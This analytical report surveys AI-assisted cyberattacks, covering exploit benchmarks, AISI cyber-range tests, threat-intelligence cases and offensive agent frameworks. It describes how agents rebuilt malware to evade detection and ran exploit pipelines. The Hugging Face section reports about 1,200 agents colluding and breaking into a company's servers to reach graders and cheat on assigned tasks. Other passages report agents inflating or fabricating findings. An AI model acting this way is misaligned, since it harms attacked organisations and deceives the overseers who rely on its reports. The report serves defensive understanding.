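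Few people would commit a crime to make $218. But the costs should fall, because nearly all the money went on checking contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker could skip more of those. The median amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit also fell by 70% across four generations of Claude models.

Earlier in 2025, Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou estimated that scanning contracts with an agent becomes profitable for an attacker once a typical flaw is worth $6,000, but for a defender only at $60,000. The thresholds differ tenfold because a thief keeps the whole sum at risk, while they assumed that a researcher who reports the flaw receives a bounty of a tenth of it. A larger bounty would narrow the gap. The GPT-5 agent's cost of $1,738 per flaw found suggests that the attacker's threshold had already dropped, although the two studies used different contracts.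 The estimate for defenders fits bounty hunters better than owners who check their own code, because an owner stands to lose the whole sum.

These sums don't show how much attackers could make from ordinary companies. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a smart contract can take money within seconds, but one who breaks into a manufacturer's network still has to find something worth stealing or encrypting and then persuade the manufacturer to pay.

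### A security firm's year-on-year comparison

In 2025 Forescout, a network security company, tested whether an inexperienced attacker could get working exploits from AI. It tried 50 models, including some that criminals advertised to each other. Of these, 55% failed to find flaws in short pieces of code and 93% failed to write exploits. Only three models contributed to a reliable exploit, and a researcher had to do much of the work.

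In 2026 the company repeated the four tasks with eight newer models, this time running as agents that could use a command line. All eight found the flaws. Four wrote a working exploit for the easier target, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, also wrote one for the harder target. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks because of its refusal training, so those tasks did not measure its skill at writing exploits.

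The models did improve, but the headline figures overstate by how much. Forescout chose the eight models it tested in 2026 because they or their predecessors had done well, while the 50 it tested in 2025 included many weak ones. It also switched from conversations with a chatbot to an agent that ran its own code. Some of the improvement must come from that change, though attackers can make it too. Gemini did worse on the harder exploit than its predecessor had. Forescout thinks the researcher's guidance in 2025 had kept small errors from derailing the earlier model, guidance the 2026 model didn't have.

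The exploit tasks were practice exercises. Forescout also gave the same eight models a real program, which runs login pages on public Wi-Fi, and asked them to find serious exploitable flaws. Only five of 40 runs succeeded, three of them by Opus 4.6. The company classed 28 runs as false positives because the model reported flaws that did not exist or could not be exploited. Kimi K2.5, which had solved every exercise, produced false positives in all five of its runs. The study was about inexperienced attackers, who would have trouble telling these reports from genuine ones.

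To address this, Forescout had agents check the findings. It ran a more elaborate scaffold on the latest version of the program, which produced 72 alerts and dismissed 66 of them. Another agent tested the remaining six against a live copy of the program and ruled out four. The last two were real and previously unknown. Forescout found two more by other means and reported all four zero-days to the program's maintainers, including one that its own staff had missed when they examined an earlier version by hand. This fits Willison's description of coding agents as brute-force tools, because the model was wrong most of the time, but that hardly mattered once its guesses could be tested with little effort.

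### From single flaws to whole networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether an agent can go on from one machine to a whole network. In one called The Last Ones, the agent has to complete 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network, following a route the designers built in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten.

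AISI staff then spent five months building a test meant to last: Zero Energy, the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network had stronger security controls than the earlier ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that it had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", so any route an agent found would be one the designers had missed.

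AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished; a fault in the testing equipment cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Nobody helped the models once they had started.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different jobs, although some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. A better comparison would be with human experts attacking the same network, but AISI has not published a time for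 them.

AISI found the models' methods more striking than their speed. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired tools as needed. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. In this report's terms, the models were both making and operating tools in one continuous effort. ExploitGym and the smart-contract tests cannot show this.

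AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures the models' capabilities rather than what OpenAI's customers can get them to do. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. It has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began much like an attacker who had already gained some access to the network. The result is therefore considerably weaker evidence that an agent can break into a well-run company from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points, outside the network and inside it, separately in the next version.

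The mistake matters much less for what the result implies about ransomware, because affiliates start inside the network anyway, often with a working login, which the models lacked. A model in this test did an affiliate's kind of work for $168. If it could do the same in real networks with defenders on duty, the economics of ransomware would change a great deal.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was more cautious about one of the same models. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of real systems, but recorded no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. AISI and OpenAI count Zero Energy as a hardened target. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range, from a network that follows good practice, which most companies' networks do not, to one that specialists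 have spent years locking down.

Weaker models are much cheaper to run, and anyone can download some of them. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, a full-length attempt on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without the provider seeing how they are used. On The Last Ones, open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. If the same lag held for Zero Energy, anyone could download a model able to solve it by the middle of 2027. But AISI warns that its earlier measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

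### Defenders, stealth and the choice of target

None of these tests included people defending the network. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no team watched for intruders and responded to them. In a real company, somebody who saw the attack could disconnect a machine, cancel a password or call in help, and the agent would have to adapt to those changes as it worked. The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for 14 days, so a 15-hour run might often end before anyone noticed it. But that figure comes mostly from human intruders, some of whom tried to avoid detection.

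Trial and error is also likely to set off alarms, which carried no penalty in AISI's earlier ranges. A model that had to stay hidden could not experiment as freely, and might do worse for that reason alone. The only direct measurement is consistent with this. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had a higher average success rate than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws (100% versus 85%) and in simulated network attacks (100% versus 94%), but was barely better at evading detection (52% versus 51%). Stealth therefore does not seem to improve automatically with attack skills, though a single comparison between two models is thin evidence for a general rule.

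Laboratory conditions can also make the agents' task harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no cloud services, both of which give real attackers ways in, and the models could not look anything up on the internet. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer openings but less to search. ExploitGym allowed one attempt per task and supplied no specialised tools. According to Thesis9, AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill in the range, but it does not show that they would do at least as well in a guarded network.

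People also chose the agents' targets in every test. AISI told its models which network to take over, and ExploitGym also specified which flaw to use. When the security companies Wiz and Irregular gave agents looser directions, the agents did worse and cost more. The experiment on new smart contracts came closest to letting agents search freely, but the researchers had first used a few simple filters to cut more than nine million contracts down to 2,849.

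The same study gives a reason to think this choice matters. Xiao and colleagues compared the difficulty of the exploits in their benchmark, measured in several ways, with the money each one brought in, and found no meaningful relationship. The amount taken depended mainly on how much the contract held. Anyone can see a contract's balance on a blockchain, but a company's network doesn't show how much an attacker could take. An attacker who cannot tell rich victims from poor ones may therefore use a very good exploit on one with nothing to steal.

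## Attack tools that agents built in real intrusions

Investigators of real attacks see less than laboratory researchers do. An AI company can read the sessions in which a customer builds a tool, but it may not see how the tool is used once the customer copies it elsewhere. A security firm that finds the tool on a victim's machine can study what it does, but usually has to infer who or what wrote it. Most known cases have good evidence of either the AI's contribution or the damage, but few have good evidence of both.

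### Ransomware for 400 dollars

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain, whom the company calls GTG-5004, who had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware cost $400, or $800 with a control panel for managing victims. For $1,200, the seller offered a tool meant to hide other programs from antivirus software.

Anthropic's analysts concluded from the seller's use of Claude that this person probably could not have written the encryption, or the parts designed to evade security software, without the model. The seller seemed unable to fix faults alone, which is better evidence of limited skill than the requests for help, since a good programmer in a hurry also asks for help.

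The analysts judged the ransomware capable, but they name no victim, and a forum listing shows only that somebody offered a program for sale. Code of this kind was not scarce, so GTG-5004 added little to the supply, but it was new for somebody with so little skill to be a supplier.

Another customer that year, a Russian-speaking developer, knew the inner workings of Windows well but still left much of the programming to Claude. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that checks files against many antivirus products, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which Anthropic took as a sign that the developer might be using the malware against victims. The developer may also have uploaded the samples to see whether anything detected them, as malware authors sometimes do.

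### Malware that agents rebuilt

By 2026 some attackers had handed the whole cycle of writing, testing and repairing their tools to AI agents. The clearest example is the Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments have linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

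The group's toolkit included malware for Windows, spyware for phones, a program that stole saved passwords, a platform for phishing and a console for managing hijacked accounts. Some agents checked whether known security products detected any of the malware. If one did, agents changed the malware and checked again until none detected it, then put the new version in place for the next operation. Coding agents are well suited to this work because each check gives a clear pass or fail. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

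The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It emptied mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

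It is less clear that the self-repairing malware made these thefts possible. The group got in mainly by phishing for access to cloud email accounts, and the North African break-in began with stolen login details. Agents still contributed, because they had also helped build the phishing platform. But Anthropic gives no figures for how often a rebuilt tool reached a victim, or how long it lasted there before it was detected again. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell how much the automatic rebuilding helped the group.

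Microsoft's account of how the group reached travellers through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi helps corroborate that the operation was real. It cannot confirm what the agents did, because only Anthropic could see that.

### Exploit research around the clock

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates in computing. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another, so these were trained people near the start of their careers.

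The group used Claude to run what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Agents examined the software of network devices, proposed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products in the group's own laboratory. They revised and retried exploits that failed, and those that worked went into a private collection. The agents continued working while the operators were away, and kept records so that later sessions could continue earlier work.

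One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Suspected flaws can turn out to be harmless, as Forescout's false positives showed, but the group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, of the type that companies install to detect intruders, and confirmed them in its laboratory. It also had working exploits for several families of network and security devices. Even if only a modest share of the findings were genuine, that would be a high rate for a small team, because a single exploit used to take weeks.

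Anthropic saw the group try to exploit the same kinds of device at government organisations in several countries, but does not say that any of these attempts succeeded. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's internal systems and retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It broke into some systems through automated exploitation and others through weak or stolen passwords and exposed control panels. Anthropic does not say which method the group used against each victim.

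The unused exploits are still a danger. Anthropic banned the accounts, but that cannot remove exploits the group has already stored on its own machines. They will keep working until the product makers find and fix the flaws.

### One hacktivist and 42 organisations

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude against political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in Europe. The activist tracked 42 organisations and broke into the internal systems of at least 14. The activist worked alone, with sub-agents that searched for weaknesses, reviewed code and checked findings from several AI models against one another.

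This case has the strongest evidence linking a newly made tool to its results. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. In the same session, Claude built a practice target and helped debug the exploit on it. The finished exploit gave the activist administrator access to at least four victims' websites. Anthropic could therefore trace the tool from first draft to break-in, which investigators can almost never do.

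Other victims had simpler weaknesses. A campaign-management platform had left a search function exposed, and the activist's agents queried it repeatedly until they had copied about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions. The activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases from all the victims combined. The databases contained details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and students' applications, some of them from minors.

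The tool that did the most lasting harm may have been a search engine that the activist built. The activist loaded it with tens of millions of rows from these thefts and from older leaks, then published it on the dark web so that visitors could look up people associated with a political movement by name. The software imports data, matches records and ranks results, as ordinary business software does. Coding agents are sold to do this kind of work, and a filter that looks for exploits would be unlikely to stop it.

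Anthropic presents the case as proof that AI can turn a low-level hacktivist into something like a state-backed group. Its records show that one person completed a lot of work in a short time, but not how much of it they could have done without AI.

### Inferring AI from the code

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that criminals had a zero-day exploit, and said it had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Its analysts had no such sessions to read, so they based this judgement on the script itself, which had many explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score. They did not think the criminals had used Google's own model, Gemini.

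The comments and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the script. They are weaker evidence for the more important claim, that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script. Google's analysts also point to the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust that the original programmer had built into the code. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because the program runs as written, while language models are fairly good at detecting when code contradicts its purpose. This makes the analysts' conclusion plausible but does not prove it.

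The zero-day exploit was also limited, because it worked only for an attacker who already had a valid password. It let that attacker bypass two-factor authentication on a popular tool for administering computers. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google alerted the software's maker first and thinks this may have prevented the attack, so the case shows that criminals had the exploit but not that they harmed anyone with it.

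Careless attackers sometimes leave stronger clues. In malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations, Google's analysts found comments that marked whole stretches of the code as unused. They think someone asked a model for harmless filler to hide the malicious part, and the model added comments labelling the filler as unused. An attacker who read the code before using it would delete such comments.

### Six hours, and a server left open

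In Google's case from September 2026, a person or group seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a team of agents. According to ITPro, the attacker planned, built and carried out a mass theft of logins in less than six hours, using an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for the agents.

Six hours is impressive, but it excludes the time someone spent writing the instructions, which were ready beforehand and served as a playbook. It is therefore a good estimate of how long the next such attack would take, but an underestimate of the work behind the first. CyberInsider reports that Google drew its findings from Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, from tracking attackers and from detections on its own platforms. These sources are stronger evidence than the style of a script.

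At that point Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but two months later it announced that it had. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system connected several language models, some commercial and some running locally. It watched for patches to widely used web software and compared the code before and after each patch to find the flaw it fixed. It then wrote an exploit for the flaw and ran it automatically.

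Such a system would give owners less time to install a patch. Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to look for zero-days, because a patch leaves much less code to search.

The server also held data stolen from victims. Google's evidence about the victims suggests the operator was most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The code comments were in Russian, and one was an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat", which reads very much like a coding assistant's advice to its user. If so, an agent may have written part of the system as well as running it.

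Otto's (2026) news article, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, goes further than the evidence by describing an attack with no person involved at any stage. The passage it quotes from Google refers only to attackers using tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". An intrusion has other stages, and a person evidently set up the system and supplied its keys.

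It is also uncertain how much of the stolen data came from exploit_agent. The same server held scripts for guessing passwords and planting backdoors, which a person could have used separately. Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The system's design and the presence of stolen data make it likely that the automation worked on at least one target, but they don't show how many.

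In a case from late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before its maker knew of them. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day, according to Riley. A new campaign, tracked by the internet-scanning monitor GreyNoise Intelligence, began four days after the disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. In one network, the attackers gained full administrative control within minutes. Investigators believe the attackers built their exploits with a model, but this is again an inference. The researchers' success at least shows that four days was enough time to build working exploits this way.

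### Frameworks that anyone can download

People had to build the scaffold for the Chinese operation GTG-1002, and Jacob Klein called that the hardest part. Others have since published similar ready-made scaffolds for testing or attacking networks, which security companies call offensive agent frameworks. A framework usually contains instructions for several cooperating agents, connections to common security tools and a memory for what the agents have found. The user supplies access to a model and names a target.

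Developers generally intend these frameworks for penetration testers, who have legitimate uses for them. But an attacker who downloads one gets much of the engineering that GTG-1002 had to do for itself. The attacker can also often replace the model with a stronger one and keep everything else, and so benefit from progress in AI with little extra work.

The best-known framework is ARTEX, which its developers made public in July 2026, according to *Test d’intrusion* (Marchive, 2026). Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI notice summarised in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026). The FBI found campaigns against organisations around the world, in sectors including manufacturing, finance, government, defence, energy and health care. The attackers used ARTEX to automate several phases of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to copying data out.

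ARTEX is one of many frameworks that attackers have used. Anthropic found that GTG-50029 and GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, both used public frameworks such as PentAGI. GTG-50020 let agents attack real companies' web applications without supervision. Google's researchers saw another attacker scan a wide range of organisations in Asia with a modified PentAGI, and saw a different one use the CAIRN framework during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Earlier in the year, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described a suspected Chinese group that used the Hexstrike and Strix frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company.

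These reports give much stronger evidence that attackers used agents than that the attacks succeeded. In the Japanese and East Asian cases, Google describes agents that looked for weaknesses and confirmed them, but not a break-in. The user of the modified PentAGI was scanning. CAIRN was used in a live intrusion, but attackers mostly use such frameworks to automate particular steps and do the rest themselves. GTG-50020 shows that persistent automated attacks can still fail. This criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, reusing a method that had worked once and adapting it slightly for each. The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but the criminal tried more than a dozen different approaches and never got it.

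Several security companies nonetheless think the frameworks have changed who can attack. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that the frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs and speed up intrusions. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* accepts that attackers are now using them successfully, and attributes this to persistence and the number of attempts rather than to new exploits. If TrustedSec is right, the frameworks are most dangerous to organisations with ordinary weaknesses that attackers previously lacked the time to find. Google's Hultquist similarly told reporters that attackers still mostly go after "known, unfixed issues".

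### Broken exploits and noisy attacks

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, patched two flaws. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits for them had appeared. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them, as Otto reports. A model can write something that looks like an exploit in a minute or two, but testing it takes longer and requires a vulnerable machine, and many people apparently published their first draft without doing so.

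This supports Selena Larson's complaint about careless users of AI, since the people who posted the broken exploits could have tested them on practice targets first. It is also a reason to be wary of measuring danger by counting exploits. Attackers' own tools may work better. People who have a working exploit often have good reason to keep it to themselves, so failures are probably overrepresented in the public collection. GTG-10007 and GTG-50029 both tested their exploits on practice targets before using them.

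Although hundreds of other people failed, at least one AI-assisted attack on PHP that month succeeded. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) attributes it to a suspected China-linked attacker, who took full control of 25 servers with a chain of exploits that may rely on the same two flaws.

The doubts about inferring AI use from code also apply to the sceptics' evidence. Google's analysts judged that the broken PHP exploits were "likely" the work of AI, but people have long published exploits that don't work. Counts of successful attacks are also weak evidence of AI use. Google recorded 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well explain part of the rise, but the count does not show who found the flaws or how, and better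 detection could also have raised it.

The evidence that automated attacks are easy to notice is firmer. The security company Huntress saw intruders using ARTEX run more than 270 commands in an hour, and found recognisable traces of the framework. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 test runs of ARTEX in a cloud environment containing decoys, which no legitimate user has reason to touch. Every run touched at least one decoy, and most did so within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and designed the test, so the result may overstate how well they work, but it fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at attacking and hardly any better at hiding.

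Noise is a weakness that attackers can partly correct. People are already copying and modifying ARTEX, and a slower version would stand out less, though speed is part of what makes the framework attractive. Until then, the noise helps only organisations that have a person or an automated system ready to act on an alert. In the PaperCut campaign, the attackers took over one network in minutes. A company that reads its alerts the next morning could use them to investigate such an attack, but not to stop it.

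## Who picks the targets and decides what is worth stealing

Anyone who breaks into computers for money or for a government has to decide which organisations to attack, where to go inside a network, which data to take and, if the aim is money, what price to ask. An attacker can hand one of these four decisions to an AI agent and keep the others. In a headline, "AI chose its own target" may mean that the agent picked a victim from the whole internet, or only that it picked one server in a network somebody had told it to attack.

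The commands an agent ran rarely show whether a person or the agent chose the target, because the agent's instructions may have named the victim. Usually only the AI company has those instructions, so much of the detail comes from three operations that Anthropic stopped. GTG-2002 was a criminal who used Claude Code in mid-2025 to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic thinks this may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month. GTG-1002 is the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Outsiders found that case hard to check. GTG-50014 is a label for several clusters of criminals active in 2026. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it.

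### Which organisations to attack

Human operators chose GTG-1002's roughly thirty targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. An operator began each campaign by entering a target, and Anthropic found that Claude had little to do with this step. Spies usually want something specific, and an agent cannot work out what that is by looking at a ministry's mail server. In the Russian group GTG-20006, a person also made each targeting decision, although agents compiled lists of people to deceive and ran much of the operation.

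GTG-2002 seems to have cared much less who the victims were. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included a framework for prioritising targets, and the agent then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. This mix suggests that they were chosen because their systems were vulnerable.

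Whether the agent chose the targets depends on how much credit the framework deserves. Anthropic concluded in August 2025 that AI had made "both strategic and tactical decisions about targeting, exploitation, and monetization". Three months later it wrote of the same case that people had been "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be accurate if a person wrote the rule for what makes a victim worth attacking and the agent picked particular victims by applying that rule to thousands of systems.

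GTG-50014 often had stolen credentials before it had chosen a victim. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. The operation tested what it found before using or selling it, so an organisation became a victim because a key to its systems worked. The criminals also graded stolen credentials by resale value, which used to be the broker's job. Anthropic does not say how much of the grading a model did. An ordinary scanning program had found the keys in the apps, and testing them needs no judgement, but it is harder to estimate what the organisation behind a key would be worth to a buyer.

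Anthropic's overall finding in September 2026 was that people are still heavily involved in selecting targets. That fits these cases if selecting includes setting the limits of an agent's search. In GTG-10007, the group of Chinese speakers with the exploit foundry, people chose the sectors to scan, and each round of findings then enlarged the list for the next round without anybody adding names. The agents' lists covered many countries, but people still decided which targets to work on themselves, and according to Anthropic they concentrated on victims in China.

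The best evidence of an agent choosing its own victims comes from outside the AI companies. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the session log of an agent that ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Its operator, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, had given it a task through a messaging app. The agent attacked systems running one product, failed, and judged that the product was not worth more effort. It then compared several others and chose one that ran on more than 25,000 systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of those systems, probed about 40, found three running vulnerable versions and broke into none.

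*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, adds that the operator sent one instruction "and walked away". That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since Unit 42 could say only that it had recovered no further instructions. Unit 42 also overstates what the agent did when it describes hundreds of hours of targeting analysis done in minutes, because checking the versions of forty systems would not take a person that long. But the log shows the agent abandoning one group of victims and choosing another, apparently without being told to.

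The same operator did better by hand, using ordinary scripts to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. The operator also returned repeatedly to a government body in Malaysia over several days, and hid the source of the later attempts. The agent had not targeted any one victim as persistently. It looked for the systems that seemed easiest to break into, and moved on if they proved difficult.

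An agent can also reject victims that its user might have wanted. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The operator told the agents not to ask questions, and they skipped several targets that Acronis considers potentially lucrative, including a Honduran military base, because they judged these out of scope. The operator was using weaker models because commercial ones had refused to carry out the attacks, and a better model might have skipped fewer of these targets. But skipping them may not have been a mistake, because Acronis could not establish what the operator wanted beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible.

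### The agents that settled on Hugging Face

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 chose the target themselves. OpenAI had set them tasks from ExploitGym, some of which were impossible, and told them to use only the flaw specified in each task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. One noticed that Hugging Face held a restricted dataset that might help, and another found working login details for the site exposed on the internet. After one agent managed to read files on the company's servers, hundreds of others joined in.

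The investigators examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought access to the program that would score their work, or information about it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent or as part of a division of labour. An AI model made these classifications and the investigators had no time to check them in detail, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Many agents identified the attack as outside their task but continued with it.

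The agents also wrongly believed that a grader would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. They could clearly choose a victim that nobody had suggested, but they did so to reach an assigned goal and for a bad reason. If a criminal gives an agent a difficult goal, it might likewise attack somebody the criminal would have preferred to leave alone.

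### Where to go inside a network

Agents have taken over more of the decision about what to steal than of the choice of targets. In GTG-1002's intrusions, Claude mapped the victim's network, picked out valuable systems such as databases, tested stolen passwords and worked out which systems each one opened. A person had to approve the first use of an exploit, the use of stolen passwords to move further into the network, and access to particularly sensitive systems. In one example from Anthropic, the agent worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

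Ten minutes is enough time for a person to stop an attack that looks unwise, but hardly enough to notice a promising route that the agent considered and left out of its summary. The person had the final say, but the agent largely determined which options they saw.

The GTG-50014 criminals supervised their agents less. They typically gave an agent a general goal, such as using a stolen login to fetch data, and let it explore, write scripts and try again until it finished. Anthropic found that the criminals often did not understand the systems they had entered. In one intrusion, they went from a stolen developer key to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

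Other operators supervised the AI more closely. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies, typing 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands. Someone who types a prompt for about every five commands is probably still directing much of the attack. The security company Bitdefender found that a person at the keyboard ran some parts of a ransomware attack on European schools and an agent running in a loop handled others, according to Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*. By contrast, the security company Sysdig presented JadePuffer as the first ransomware attack that an agent planned and carried out entirely without a person directing it, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*.

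These cases show that agents make such decisions, but not how well. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* provides a controlled comparison. The two companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real security failure, and gave them to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An experienced penetration tester had already solved all ten. Given one site at a time, the agents solved nine. Six of the nine cost less than $1 per success, counting failed attempts, and the other three between $1 and $10.

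The researchers then told the agents to find flaws anywhere on the domain that hosted the sites. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and tested each superficially, whereas the human tester had concentrated on whatever looked promising. They also tended to exaggerate minor findings when they had no clear sign of success.

The same weakness appeared in a real investigation, when Wiz asked an agent to work out how an intruder had entered a customer's system. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A person then found the answer in about five minutes by searching more widely. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had given the agent a few partial results to start from, and it kept to those.

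Poor judgement of this kind may not deter attackers, because even with the broad instructions a success cost no more than $10, and at that price they can tolerate a lot of wasted effort. The models also date from 2025, and agents have probably become better at deciding where to look since then. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way through AISI's Zero Energy network, where the designers had not built in a route. But Zero Energy had the fixed goal of taking over the network, so it did not test whether an agent could tell which of several equally accessible systems held something worth stealing.

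### Which data to take

According to Anthropic, the agent in GTG-2002's operation chose which data to steal. It took patient records, bank details, social security numbers and a defence contractor's export-controlled arms documents. It then organised thousands of individual records so the criminal could make money from them.

GTG-1002's agent did similar work to gather intelligence. At one technology company, it searched the databases, identified proprietary information and sorted its findings by intelligence value. A person then reviewed the results and approved what to take. In Anthropic's example, the agent worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. As with the choice of route, a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary relies heavily on the agent's judgement.

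That judgement was unreliable. During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Trying a password exposes the first kind of error immediately, but catching the second requires someone who already knows what is public to read the document. The agent saves less labour when its work needs more of this checking.

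Attackers can avoid deciding what is worth stealing by taking everything. The GTG-50014 criminals usually went straight for customer databases. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and at an airline they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Sorting the data during the theft would have slowed them down, and they could do it later on their own machines, where the victim could not interrupt them.

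Sometimes sorting the data also means choosing further victims. When the group broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses, it extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of that company's customers. In another such case, Anthropic counted thousands of customers. Because the theft did not require selecting those businesses first, someone has to decide afterwards which of them to threaten. An agent that can read all the files is well placed to make a shortlist.

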